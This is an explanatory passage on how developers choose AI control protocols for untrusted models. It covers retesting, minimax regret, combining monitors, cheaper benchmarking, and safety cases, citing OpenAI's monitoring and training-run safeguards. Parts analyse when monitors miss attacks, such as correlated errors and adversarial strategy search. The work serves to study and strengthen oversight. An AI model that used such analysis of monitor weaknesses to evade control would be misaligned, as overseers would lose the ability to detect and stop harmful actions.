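A lead of 20 points is hardly worth checking unless the developer expects the setting to matter a great deal. With a lead of 5 points and an *s* of 20, retesting gains nearly 6 points on average. Retesting two protocols takes about 580 harmful attempts to resolve a 10-point difference, plus honest runs and an opponent fitted to each protocol. A shortlist of two can also leave out the best candidate, as it would have in the re-test of image classifiers, where the best one had the third-highest published score.

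If the developer can't build a realistic test, they can instead list plausible scenarios and choose the protocol with the smallest worst-case regret. Decision theorists call this minimax regret. The figures in this example are invented and represent the share of attacks stopped.

| | Work resembles coding | Sessions are much longer | Opponent gains a strategy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
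| Protocol P | 85% | 60% | 45% | 25 points |
| Protocol Q | 78% | 70% | 66% | 7 points |
| Protocol R | 67% | 72% | 70% | 18 points |

Q is never the best protocol, but it is never far behind. Choosing it gives up 7 points of safety if the work turns out to resemble coding after all. Minimax regret selects Q even though R has the highest guaranteed safety, at 67% against Q's 66%. Adding a bad protocol can also change the rule's choice. If the developer adds a fourth protocol that stops 20%, 90% and 40% of attacks, Q's largest regret rises to 20 points while R's stays at 18, so the rule switches to R although neither Q nor R has changed. Minimax regret is therefore most useful for spotting a protocol like P, whose lead depends on one favourable scenario.

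The third option is to combine protocols so that less depends on their ranking. This is a good hedge when the protocols miss different attacks. Suppose two monitors each catch 70% of attacks and raise false alarms on 2% of honest work, and the system responds when either raises a flag. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 91% of attacks but raises false alarms on about 4% of honest work. To bring false alarms back to 2%, each monitor needs a stricter threshold. If each then catches 60% of attacks, the pair catches 84%. But if both miss the same attacks and raise false alarms on different honest work, the pair catches only 60%, less than the 70% that either monitor caught alone at the original threshold.

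Some evidence suggests that different procedures around a model fail on different cases. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models, even though no scaffold was much better overall. Two protocols with similar averages may likewise fail on different cases. Combining them would create a new protocol, though, and its rank in a new setting would be as uncertain as any other protocol's.

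OpenAI relies on several layers of protection. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its expanded monitoring uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company estimates that this adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, so false alarms also take up working time. OpenAI also cuts the clusters that train its frontier models off from the internet. A restriction like that limits some kinds of harm even if a developer chooses the wrong protocol.

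When two candidate protocols are close and the work could cause serious harm, retesting is the best of these options, because the developer measures how the protocols perform in the target setting instead of guessing. The other options are more attractive when the developer can't reproduce that setting or can't wait.

### Is retesting too expensive?

A company may use agents for dozens of kinds of work and replace its models several times a year. Retesting every protocol for every combination of work and model would take more skilled attackers and computing power than most companies have, and the models might be out of date before the tests ended.

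Part of this work is avoidable. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers repeatedly test it on 519 questions, and each full run takes about three hours. She and Lin used 287 earlier runs to choose smaller sets of questions, then checked how closely those sets matched the full set's ranking of 287 later runs.

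| Questions | Spearman's ρ with the full run | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 100, chosen at random | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 100, spread evenly by difficulty | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 200, spread evenly by difficulty | 0.97 | 0.86 |

A fifth of the questions preserved most of the order, and choosing them carefully worked only slightly better than choosing them at random. A method that chose each of 200 questions based on the previous answers estimated the score with an average error of about one percentage point. She and Lin still adopted the fixed sets because those were simpler to run.

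These figures slightly overstate how well the smaller sets match the full run, because their answers are also part of the full run and any luck in them affects both rankings. Even at a τ of 0.77, about one pair in nine changes order, and close candidates are the most likely to swap. The larger problem for control protocols is the opponent, because someone has to search for each protocol's weaknesses. Developers can reuse a small set of honest tasks, but using fewer questions doesn't reduce the work of that search.

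A developer who needs a protocol that does well across many kinds of work can also save money by testing a few tasks of each kind rather than testing a few kinds thoroughly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports that running its full set of nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, while about 14 tasks from each would have reached a projected reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. The smaller test can show where two protocols seem to swap ranks, and the developer can then use the expensive attackers there.

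The objection holds for retesting everything, but it is much weaker for retesting two closely ranked protocols on the work that could do the most damage. A developer who can't do even that could keep the untrusted model out of the new setting for now, or give it fewer permissions there.

### Safety cases

Developers who are required to write a safety case may have to address explicitly whether their evidence carries over from one setting to another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. Under either definition, a result from coding tasks supports a safety case for shell sessions only if the developer also argues that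 it carries over.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or reactors. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, so a developer choosing a protocol for everyday coding or shell work would need a separate argument. By November, OpenAI had written that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

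In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines, which include worst-case stress tests, written dissents and approval by senior leaders. But thezvi doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and is wary of arguments that rely on listing risks. Lists of scenarios for minimax regret or of an opponent's strategies have the same weakness, because they may omit the one that matters.

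A ranking can play only a small part in a safety case, by helping to explain why the developer chose one protocol over the alternatives. To show that the chosen protocol is safe enough, the developer needs a score from the relevant setting. If the ranking comes from another setting, the case should state how the new setting differs, such as in the length of sessions, the trusted model's ability to do the work and the strategies available to an opponent. It should also state how large a reversal the developer could tolerate. A written dissent could then argue that the order will reverse, giving reviewers a specific claim to test.

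Competition gives developers a reason to skip that work. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued for common standards partly because its own pause in September had been costly while rivals carried on. Retesting protocols in each important setting raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and a shared requirement would let a careful developer retest without falling behind.
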